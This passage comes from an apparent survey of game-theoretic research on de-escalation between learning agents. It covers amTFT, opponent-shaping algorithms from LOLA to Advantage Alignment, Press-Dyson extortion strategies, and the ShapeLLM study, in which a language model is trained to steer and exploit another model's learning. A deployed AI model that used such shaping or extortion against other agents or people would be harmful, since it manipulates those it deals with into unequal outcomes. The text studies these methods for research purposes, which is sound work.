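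If the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial standard. The disagreement arises because the game's payoffs are asymmetric, as they are in most real conflicts.

An agent trained to maximise the sum of payoffs chooses Bach, and one trained to avoid inequality chooses Stravinsky. If they hold the first and second roles respectively, each insists on the concert that favours it, and both earn nothing. Neither gains from the mismatch, so an amTFT agent does not classify it as defection and has no response to it. The agents stay stuck without punishing each other.

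Punishment appeared in a version of Coins with two coins on the board. Both players must step onto the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them benefits more from it than the other. Only one player can collect the "disagreement coin". The total reward is highest if the players always take the cooperation coin. Under an objective that also penalizes inequality, the player who benefits less should sometimes take the disagreement coin, but a utilitarian agent treats this as defection and punishes it by waiting, so that nobody collects anything.

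The researchers scored each pair of amTFT agents from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result under either welfare function. "Flexible" agents, described below, accept both:

| | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequality-averse | Second player flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First player inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
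| **First player flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation almost disappeared in one of the two mixed pairings, while the other scored 0.92. This is probably because agents clash only when each one's standard favours itself. If the more fortunate player is willing to share and the other asks for nothing, neither has a reason to punish the other.

The problem also arises without amTFT. Stastny and colleagues tested Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, which has no explicit welfare function. Separately trained agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky, different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate when paired. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that cooperative policies are interchangeable.

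### Agents that can change their standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive version of amTFT. The agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, the agent picks again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that a different welfare function can't explain, which keeps an honest disagreement from starting a cycle of mutual punishment.

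Making just one agent flexible is often enough to raise the score substantially. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of standards did not overlap.

But a flexible agent gives its partner a reason to be stubborn. Suppose that each company decides before deployment whether its agent will insist on its preferred concert or accept either. If two flexible agents end up at each concert equally often, and the few rounds they need to coordinate don't matter, the average payoffs are:

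| | Second agent insists on Stravinsky | Second agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First agent is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each company does better by insisting when the other's agent is flexible (4 instead of 3 for the first company, 2 instead of 1.5 for the second) and by being flexible when the other's agent is stubborn. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and the worst outcome occurs when neither does. A company gets its preferred outcome if it can credibly announce a stubborn agent first, so both have an incentive to commit before they know what the other has done.

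Adding standards to an agent's set protects the agent from complete failure, and Stastny and colleagues argue that this gives companies a reason to include more than their favourite. However, they found a basic conflict between cooperating with many kinds of partner and resisting exploitation. An agent can favour its own standard when it picks again, but it then takes longer to agree with a partner that favours a different one.

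Limiting the set to impartial standards reduces the possible losses. If one agreement gives the two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, the second player prefers the second agreement, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher. A flexible agent can therefore refuse that agreement without rejecting any reasonable idea of fairness. A partner can still choose whichever impartial standard favours it, and its moves would look the same as those of a partner that sincerely held that standard.

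To apply any of these standards, an agent must also know how much its partner values each outcome. Stastny and colleagues gave their agents this information. Real negotiators would have to estimate it or ask, and a partner that expects a concession to make the outcome more equal has a reason to understate its gains.

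## Making the first conciliatory move: agents that anticipate a partner's learning

An initiator that can't tell how its partner will respond has to cooperate for two rounds. At the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, this is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least a little over one in ten. A lower chance is enough if the initiator learns before the next round whether its partner will reciprocate, for instance because the partner can send a reliable message. The initiator then risks only 1 point to gain 2 points in every later round. Those gains are worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 points, so the move is worthwhile if the chance that the partner reciprocates is above 1 in 18.

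The threshold also depends on how much the future matters (δ). In general it is (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is one in two at δ = 0.5 and one in 198 at δ = 0.99.

### Why naive learners keep defecting

A naive learner evaluates each move against its partner's current policy. If the partner currently defects whatever happens, cooperating loses a point every time, and the next update makes the learner cooperate less. The partner might learn to reciprocate after enough attempts, but the naive learner's update doesn't account for this.

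The partner must also reciprocate often enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q if the learner has just cooperated, and never otherwise. If a learner that usually defects tries cooperating once, it loses 1 point. It then gains 4q points on average by defecting on the next move, because defecting earns 5 points instead of 1 when the partner cooperates. At δ = 0.9, the attempt raises the learner's score only if q is above 0.28. Untrained agents usually fall well short of this threshold, because a random policy cooperates about as often after a defection as after a cooperative move.

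Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.96. Each player received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. The pairs ended with an average reward of −1.98 a round, so they were defecting almost all the time.

### Looking ahead through the partner's learning step

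Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), was the first to make a learner take account of its effect on its partner's learning, an approach now called opponent shaping. The derivation starts from the naive update, in which agent 1 changes its parameters by

η₁ × ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction in θ₁ that increases agent 1's value fastest, and η₁ is the size of the step. Agent 1 assumes that its partner is a naive learner and will take a similar step:

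Δθ₂ = η₂ × ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

A LOLA agent maximises its value after this step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), instead of its value now. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last part is the partner's predicted step multiplied by what agent 1 gains from it. Agent 1 can influence that step because the partner's gradient depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed, gives the LOLA update:

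change in θ₁ = η₁ × ∇₁V₁ + η₁η₂ × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive update. The second multiplies ∇₂V₁, which is what agent 1 would gain from each possible change in its partner's policy, by ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is how agent 1's policy affects the partner's incentive to make that change. Agent 1 therefore moves towards policies that give its partner an incentive to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

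A small example shows where this leads. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 has just cooperated, and with probability y if agent 2 has just defected. All three probabilities start at zero, so both agents always defect. With the standard payoffs and no discounting, agent 1's update has these parts (leaving out the common factor η₁):

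| Agent 1's probability of cooperating | Naive term | LOLA's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperation (x) | 0 | +16η₂ |
| After defection (y) | −1 | −20η₂ |

A naive learner has no reason to change x, because its partner never cooperates. LOLA's extra term raises x because agent 1 would gain 4 points per unit of q, and each unit of x adds 4 points to agent 2's incentive to cooperate. Once x passes 1/4, agent 2 gains by cooperating and starts learning to do so.

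The extra term also pushes agent 1 away from cooperating after a defection, because doing so would reward the partner for defecting. If η₂ is above 0.05, this push is stronger than that of the naive term. In this example, LOLA ends mutual defection by making agent 1 ready to reciprocate cooperation, and the partner learns to make the first move. Agent 1 becomes no more willing to go first itself.

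This route out of a feud is difficult if defection is well established. An agent that learns from sampled games gets no information about x until its partner happens to cooperate. Agents also commonly store each probability as an unbounded number and convert it with a sigmoid function, which is almost flat near 0 and 1. If all three probabilities start at 1% instead of 50%, the extra term for x becomes about 10,000 times smaller, while the naive term for y becomes only about 20 times smaller.

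### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner over 50 runs each. Some calculated the gradients exactly, and others estimated them from batches of games:

| Pair | Gradients | Share playing tit-for-tat | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive | Estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

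The rewards are a safer measure than the percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had really played tit-for-tat with each other, the average reward across all naive pairs would have been about −1.8, so the percentages probably include partial matches. But the difference in reward is large, and it shows that LOLA pairs mostly cooperated.

An agent also benefits from switching to LOLA even if its partner does not. In a separate comparison, two naive learners earned −1.99 each. A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned −1.28, while its partner earned −1.54. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. A second-order version, which assumes its partner uses LOLA, earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, slightly less than a standard LOLA agent did. In a round-robin tournament of 1,000 episodes per pairing, LOLA had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ahead of four older learning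 algorithms.

In Coins, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had direct access to their partner's parameters, which a rival is unlikely to provide. When they had to model the partner from its observed behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins regardless of colour.

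### Partners that are shaping too

LOLA's assumption that the partner is a naive learner is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed the consequences with two riders on a tandem who face opposite directions. They pedal with efforts x and y, and their losses are

(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider wants to pedal forwards, but both lose if their efforts don't roughly cancel out. The equilibria are the points where x + y = 1, with an average loss of zero. Each LOLA rider instead pushes harder, expecting the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3 and lose 4/9 each on average.

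The same mistake does much more harm in chicken. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, tested a version in which two drivers head towards each other. Each driver lost 100 points in a crash, and a driver who went straight while the other swerved gained 1. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 points, while two naive learners averaged about zero. So an algorithm that ends mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma can cause disastrous escalation in another game.

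Letcher and colleagues' remedy, stable opponent shaping, multiplies the troublesome shaping term in the LOLA update by a number between 0 and 1. The agent uses LOLA when the number is 1 and an older method called LookAhead when it is 0. LookAhead predicts the partner's next step but doesn't try to influence it. The algorithm lowers the number when shaping would pull too strongly against the LookAhead update, or when both agents' gradients are close to zero. Over 300 runs of the tandem game, stable opponent shaping had an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA.

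In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents using stable opponent shaping learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents did, while LookAhead agents mostly defected. An agent evidently has to influence how its partner learns as well as predict it.

An algorithm that reliably settles at stable points may settle at bad ones, which is a drawback for ending feuds. Letcher and colleagues deliberately used a low cutoff for switching off shaping near such points so that their agents would avoid poor outcomes.

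Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) addressed the false assumption in *COLA*. Moving up a level at a time, with each agent assuming that its partner uses LOLA, then that its partner assumes this too, and so on, does not always correct it, because the sequence can diverge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, a measure of the mismatch between assumed and actual updates rose from 128 for LOLA to 131,072 at the sixth level.

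COLA avoids the sequence by training two neural networks, one to compute each agent's update. Training penalises any difference between an agent's update and the best update given the other network's output. This nearly eliminated the mismatch, and COLA converged over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. However, Willi and colleagues proved that even consistent updates can push agents away from stable points, so the false assumption was not the whole cause of LOLA's instability.

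COLA agents earned a nearly optimal joint score in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without learning tit-for-tat. A high joint score therefore doesn't show that either agent would retaliate against a defector or respond to a concession.

### Policies that behave alike but learn differently

Neural networks with different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that one LOLA update could turn two such networks into very different policies. This makes it especially hard to learn from a model of the partner, because an agent may infer its partner's behaviour correctly and still predict the wrong update.

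Their algorithm, POLA, limits changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. In its ideal form, agent 1 chooses the policy that maximises

V₁(new policy, partner's next policy) − β × (change in agent 1's action probabilities)

The method assumes that the partner makes a similar calculation in response. The partner's next policy depends on agent 1's new one, so agent 1 can still shape the partner's learning, but two networks that behave alike now lead to the same update. Agents usually can't compute this update exactly, so they approximate it with many small gradient steps, which requires many more simulated games.

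Zhao and colleagues tested agents with a one-round memory over 20 runs for each setting. When the policy was a simple list of probabilities, LOLA always learned tit-for-tat. With neural networks, it failed in the settings where cooperation brought relatively little reward, while POLA still succeeded. When agents could remember the whole game, LOLA agents often learned to defect permanently. POLA agents almost always cooperated with one another and mostly defected against a partner that never cooperated, and they did about as well when they had to model their partner.

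In Coins, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative reward, whereas LOLA agents quickly learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues caution that their LOLA results are not directly comparable with the original ones, but the difference suggests that LOLA's earlier success in Coins depended on details of the setup.

### Cheaper methods

POLA agents have to simulate their partner's learning, which takes a lot of computation. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found a way to avoid this. A LOQA agent assumes that its partner chooses actions according to their Q values:

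probability of an action ∝ exp(its Q value)

With two actions of equal value, the partner chooses each half the time. If the Q value of cooperating rises by 1, the partner cooperates 73% of the time. The agent can lower the Q value of defecting by defecting more often after the partner defects, and raise the Q value of cooperating by cooperating more often after the partner cooperates. It can use a standard reinforcement learning estimate of how each change in its policy affects these values, so it doesn't need second derivatives or simulated learning steps.

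In a three-by-three version of Coins, LOQA agents trained for two hours and POLA agents for eight. LOQA agents earned 0.3 a step with each other, close to the 0.35 that unconditional cooperators earn, and lost only 0.05 a step to a constant defector. On larger boards, an agent needs more steps to retaliate, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. All LOQA runs met a demanding standard for both cooperation and resistance to exploitation on boards up to six by six, while POLA met it only on the smallest board. LOQA works only on partners whose behaviour roughly follows their Q values.

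Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the idea further. The advantage of an action is its Q value minus the value of the state, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual play. In the new method, agent 1 replaces its own advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × A₂

A₂ is the partner's advantage at the current step, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of shaping. The extra term favours actions that help the partner if recent play has gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly. For example, suppose that helping would lose agent 1 half a point (A₁ = −0.5) and gain the partner one (A₂ = 1), with βγ = 0.5. If agent 1's past advantages sum to 2, the adjusted advantage is +0.5, so the agent learns to help. If they sum to −2, the adjusted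 advantage is −1.5, so it learns not to help.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA, under some assumptions, contain a similar product of the two agents' advantages. Because the new formula only changes the advantage, it fits easily into PPO. In their largest test, *Commons Harvest Open*, seven agents see only part of the map and share apples that can run out, as in Harvest. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a trained exploiter, their agent scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. These figures are for the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower.

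*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of agents, adding up the extra terms for all of an agent's partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

For de-escalation, the most important result may be Duque and colleagues' proof that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This protects established cooperation, but permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. If both agents always defect and expect to keep doing so, neither move is better or worse than usual, so the formula does not change their behavior. In the earlier example, LOLA's extra term did raise x from exactly that position, so the tendency to leave equilibria that makes LOLA unstable can also be useful.

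### Shaping over many learning steps

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, but a partner may need many steps to give up defection. Lu and colleagues solved this by treating the partner's whole learning process as a larger game. Each step of this larger game is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent chooses a policy for it, collects the total reward, and then sees how the partner has changed its policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the agent on this larger game without any knowledge of the partner's learning algorithm.

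This agent averaged −0.51 a round against a naive learner over 100 of the learner's learning steps, while the learner averaged −2.14. The agent played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then exploited it. To get agents that cooperate with one another, Lu and colleagues first trained them with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with copies of the agent. The resulting agents averaged −1.01 a round with each other and mostly played tit-for-tat.

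Both results fit the example with x and y. The agent led its partner towards cooperation by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, without having to keep making unanswered concessions.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) made the approach work in more complex games in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It keeps this memory across all the games it plays with a partner, so it can track both the partner's recent moves and how the partner is learning.

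Khan and colleagues tested it in a grid game where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two players interact, the mix of coins each one holds determines its probability of cooperating. These are the average rewards per game:

| Agent | Agent's reward | Naive partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

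Shaper did this in an unusual way, by picking up almost all the coins early on, especially the defect coins, so that its partner could collect little except cooperate coins. The partner earned some reward from these and learned to prefer them. This is more like disarming an opponent than making a concession, and it works only if one side can remove the other's means of defecting.

Khan and colleagues also found that an agent with no memory did about as well as Shaper in Coins, because an agent can often tell from the positions of players and coins who has just defected. A skilled agent can stop a beginner from learning by reaching every coin first. Success in Coins is therefore weak evidence that an agent can remember a partner's behaviour and reciprocate over long periods.

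### What the trained agents do after mutual defection

All these methods work mainly by changing what a partner learns during training. The policy they most often produce in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which never cooperates first once both sides are defecting. Foerster and colleagues report that most of their trained agents cooperate at the start of a game and after their partner has cooperated. If two such agents stopped learning and were placed in a state of mutual defection, they would probably keep defecting. An amTFT agent, in contrast, is designed to return to cooperation.

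Training rarely makes the probabilities exactly 0 or 1, so these agents may occasionally cooperate by chance after mutual defection, but this often fails to restore mutual cooperation. Suppose two otherwise perfect tit-for-tat players each cooperate 20% of the time after mutual defection. When mutual defection ends, eight times out of nine it is because only one of them cooperated. The two then take turns defecting, as they would after a single error during cooperation, and average 2.5 points each per round.

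Full cooperation would require a second conciliatory move in a row, but an agent with a one-round memory can't stop after two, because its memory doesn't record how many it has made. If it always cooperates after mutual defection and after being exploited, a permanent defector can exploit it in every round. Agents with recurrent networks have enough memory to make two conciliatory moves and then stop, but they would have to learn to do so.

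The usual training and evaluation give agents little reason to learn to make the first conciliatory move. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that once their agents cooperated reliably, the games contained so few defections that the agents became less likely to retaliate. Such games would also give agents little practice at getting out of mutual defection. Researchers commonly test agents against a partner that always defects, where every conciliatory move lowers the score. At the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperated for two rounds out of every 20 would lose an average of 0.1 points a round in this test and appear slightly easier to exploit. Zhao and colleagues' agents scored close to the best possible result in this test, so they can't have made many such attempts.

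A more useful test would give two trained agents a history of mutual defection, stop further learning, and measure how often and how quickly they return to cooperation. Starting training from established defection would also be informative. Letcher and colleagues started with agents that cooperated about half the time on average, which makes cooperation much easier to reach than starting from established mutual defection.

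In a related test, Khan and colleagues stopped a naive partner from learning after two games. If the frozen partner was a defector, Shaper settled into mutual defection with it. This was the right response to a partner that could no longer change, and it shows that Shaper can limit its losses. The test didn't examine whether Shaper would notice if such a partner later became willing to cooperate.

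The negotiation game of Duque and colleagues comes closer to a recovery from mutual defection. Two agents bid between 0 and 5 for items that one of them values at 5 and the other at 1. Each receives a share based on the bids. Bidding 5 for everything is defection, while a cooperative agent bids 5 for the items it values more and 1 for the rest. For one item of each kind, the payoffs work out as follows:

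| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| **Agent defects** | 4.67, 2.67 | 3, 3 |

In Duque and colleagues' sample games, two agents trained with Advantage Alignment defect at first and then become steadily more cooperative, while two PPO agents keep defecting. Because bids can take any value, the agents can make small concessions and increase them, much as Osgood proposed. The payoffs make this easier, since an agent loses only 0.33 by fully conceding to a defector and each agent gains 1.33 from mutual cooperation. But both agents had the same kind of training, so the gradual opening may be a habit they share. An agent that had learned it would still need a partner that recognised the first small concession and reciprocated.

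## Exploitation of agents that adapt

A partner that recognises a concession can also take advantage of it. Lu and colleagues' agent led a naive learner into cooperation and then exploited that learner, which earned less than it would have from mutual defection. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to its rewards is easier to bring out of a feud, but also easier to lead into an unequal arrangement.

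In the prisoner's dilemma, one player can outscore the other only by defecting while the other cooperates, and a player that comes out ahead this way exploits its partner. With the standard payoffs, the exploited partner may get less than the 1 point a round it would have had from continued mutual defection. Under extortion, the partner gets more than 1 point and does best by cooperating, but the extorter keeps most of the gains.

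### Press and Dyson's extortion strategies

Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unequal split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. A player with a memory of one round can enforce the relation

extorter's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

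Here 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. The relation holds in the long run whatever the partner does, even if the partner has a longer memory.

With χ = 3, one such extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. The long-run averages work out as follows:

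| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The partner can't raise its own average score without raising the extorter's by three times as much. The partner does best by cooperating in every round, even though the extorter then defects in 4 rounds out of 11. A greedier extorter leaves its partner with less reason to cooperate. At χ = 10, the extorter's best score is 4.13 and the partner's is 1.31, and as χ grows further, the partner's best score falls towards 1.

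This extorter never makes a conciliatory move after mutual defection, but it rewards a partner that makes one. A partner that cooperates once and then goes back to defecting loses 1 point, but the extorter cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If that happens, the extorter cooperates for two rounds on average, and the partner gains 4 points in each. On average, the partner therefore gains (7/26) × 8 − 1, or about 1.15 points, so even a learner that always defects can discover that cooperating raises its score. Press and Dyson simulated learners that improved their scores in small steps against an extorter with χ = 5. The learners always ended at the extorter's best result, with 3.94 points for the extorter and 1.59 for themselves.

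A tit-for-tat player can't be extorted in this way, because its long-run average score always equals its partner's. The relation the extorter enforces between the two scores allows them to be equal only at 1 point each, so the two players end in mutual defection. Two extorters with fixed strategies also end in mutual defection.

### Refusing an unequal split

Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A partner that thinks the extorter might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate until the extorter demands less. But if the extorter's strategy is fixed, refusing only hurts both players.

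Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles and asked what happens if the partner's strategy is fixed and the extorter adapts. They found several classes of "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter earns less the more it demands. One example is a generous player that enforces

3 − own average = 2 × (3 − partner's average)

This player accepts twice as large a shortfall from full cooperation as its partner does. Against extorters with different values of χ, the averages are:

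| Extortion factor (χ) | Extorter's average | Generous player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extorter that adapts to this generous player will lower its demands until the split is equal. But if the extorter never adapts, the generous player earns 1.40 at χ = 3, less than the 1.91 it could have earned by giving in. The side that can't or won't adapt has the advantage, as in the game of chicken between companies with stubborn and flexible agents.

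People seem to respond to this difference. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which people cooperated less with extorters, which lowered both sides' payoffs. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment that paired people with computer players. People resisted extortion less when the games were long and they knew that their partner was a computer. Under these conditions, extortion earned more than generosity, and by the end more than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

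### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could exploit another by influencing its training. Both players used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each move with a single token, C or D. Defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of the usual 5, and the other payoffs were standard.

The ShapeLLM method divides training into trials of five 20-round games. The partner is a naive learner that sees the rules and the previous round's moves, and PPO updates its weights after every game. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began. Its weights change only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five games. Training can therefore favour moves that lose the shaper points in one game but change the partner's play so that the shaper scores more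 in later games.

Two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each a round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10, which implies that the shaper defected on a cooperating partner in about 96% of rounds. This is much more exploitative than extortion, which at these payoffs could never earn more than about 3.67 or push the partner below 1.

The partner would have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so its policy was far from a best reply. The shaper led it to this policy in stages during training. It first reduced its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the partner cooperating, and finally stopped most of its remaining cooperation. By then, the partner presumably defected too rarely to learn that defecting would earn it more points.

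Partners that were less cooperative at first were no safer from exploitation. Those that began by cooperating about a quarter of the time ended with 0.07 a round, though the shapers cooperated with them for longer before exploiting them. A partner could see this period of cooperation as a sincere attempt at de-escalation.

The shaper succeeded because its training covered several of its partner's updates, not because it had extra information. A naive learner given a count of the outcomes so far in each game still ended in mutual defection with its partner.

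The researchers also tried using shaping to produce cooperation. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then earned 5.88 and its partner 2.86, close to full cooperation, whereas two naive learners with the same payoffs still defected. So a shaper can lead a selfish learner out of mutual defection, but the higher payoff had removed this shaper's reason to exploit its partner afterwards. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperated and its partner exploited it by defecting.

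Stag hunt gave a cleaner result because the researchers didn't have to alter its payoffs. Two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer but earns less. Pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. Shaping helped both players here because the shaper had nothing to gain by exploiting its partner.

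All these results come from one small model that couldn't send messages, and the researchers tested each shaper with the partner it had trained with. The results don't show whether a shaper could do the same to an unfamiliar partner or a larger model.

### How extortion could lead to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues argued from three premises in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that vulnerability to extortion can help learning agents cooperate.

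Adaptive agents can be extorted. A naive learner moves towards whatever behaviour raises its own reward, and against an extorter, that behaviour is cooperation.

Agents that meet naive learners will learn to extort them. Meulemans and colleagues trained "learning-aware" agents, which see several games in a row and so can observe how their partner's policy changes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, such an agent learned to extort a naive learner even when it started by always defecting.

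The third premise is that two extorters push each other towards cooperation if both keep learning. Two fixed extorters end in mutual defection, but the extortion relation explains why two that learn can leave it. At the standard payoffs, mutual defection gives the players 2 points in total, and every other outcome gives them more. If one player enforces χ = 3, the other receives a quarter of whatever they earn together above 2 points, so it gains by cooperating more. This applies to both extorters, so both have a reason to move away from extortion. In the experiments, two agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained with each other.

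The argument predicts that agents need both naive learners as partners, which give them a reason to stop defecting, and other extorters, which give them a reason to stop extorting. Meulemans and colleagues found that mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. These agents could no longer watch a partner learn between games, so they could not learn from experience that defecting now would make the partner less cooperative later.

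Training such agents requires careful accounting. A naive learner usually updates its policy from a batch of B games, so one action in one game has only a small effect on the update, but the update then affects all B games that follow. The learning-aware policy gradient therefore credits each action with

(1/B) × reward from the rest of the current game + average reward, across the batch, from all later games

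and adds up the contributions from all B games. Meulemans and colleagues found that Lu and colleagues' rule gives the current game too much weight. When they used it to train the same kind of neural network, the whole group ended up defecting. With the corrected rule, the agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, although nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

The rule also worked in CleanUp-Lite, the river-cleaning game. Naive partners zapped less and did more of the cleaning than the learning-aware agent. They still earned more than naive partners of agents trained with other methods, so both agents did better even though one exploited the other. Learning-aware agents that played each other shared the cleaning more evenly.

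### Extortion within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues had to designate some agents as naive learners and others as learning-aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found that the same agent can be both (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). If an agent adapts to its partner during a game through in-context learning, the partner can extort it within that game. The agent can also learn to extort others, because training updates its weights over many games.

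The agents trained on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players with a one-round memory and five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they were facing.

Agents trained with A2C, a standard policy gradient method, learned to cooperate with each other. So did agents trained with a new method, predictive policy improvement, which uses a neural network to predict the course of the game. An agent trained this way simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts its policy towards actions with better predicted results.

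Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse into mutual defection. One was to remove the random players, so the agents no longer needed to learn to adapt during a game. The other was to tell each agent who its partner was, including a random player's exact probabilities. An agent with this information can choose a good reply immediately, so it doesn't have to adapt and its partner has less opportunity to shape it.

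Weis and colleagues then tested each premise separately, mainly with the new method:

1. Agents trained only against random players learned to identify a partner's strategy and switch to a good reply within a game.
2. The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, even though the frozen agent's weights never changed.
3. Two agents that had learned extortion then trained with each other. They became more cooperative, both within games and over the course of training.

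This supports the argument more strongly than the final cooperation alone would, because that cooperation could have had other causes. It also shows that a model with frozen weights can still be extorted if it adapts to what happens in the conversation or game.

### Limits of the argument

Even in these experiments, mutual extortion didn't always lead to cooperation. In the third test, some pairs trained with A2C moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. Meulemans and colleagues found a more systematic failure in LOLA, which normally predicts its partner's next learning step. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few steps ahead, but when they looked 20 steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. After 20 steps, the predicted partner differed so much from the real one that the agents were in effect training only against naive learners.

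The games were also small. Weis and colleagues used recurrent networks with a memory of 128 numbers, and a player could reveal much of its strategy in a few moves. In a long negotiation, an agent might not recognise extortion or connect its own concessions with later changes in its partner.

Unequal power is a larger problem, because the third premise requires two agents that can both extort. If only one can, the process stops at extortion, or at something worse, as in ShapeLLM. Both situations occurred in the mixed groups of Meulemans and colleagues, where the learning-aware agents cooperated with one another but continued to extort the naive learners whose presence had made this cooperation possible.

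The argument is also of little use with partners that do not adapt. An agent can't shape a permanent defector, and its best reply to a fixed extorter is to give in. A developer that knows other agents will adapt therefore has a reason to deploy an agent that extorts and never changes. In repeated dealings, other developers could respond with agents that refuse to give in, but two unyielding agents might then stay in a feud.

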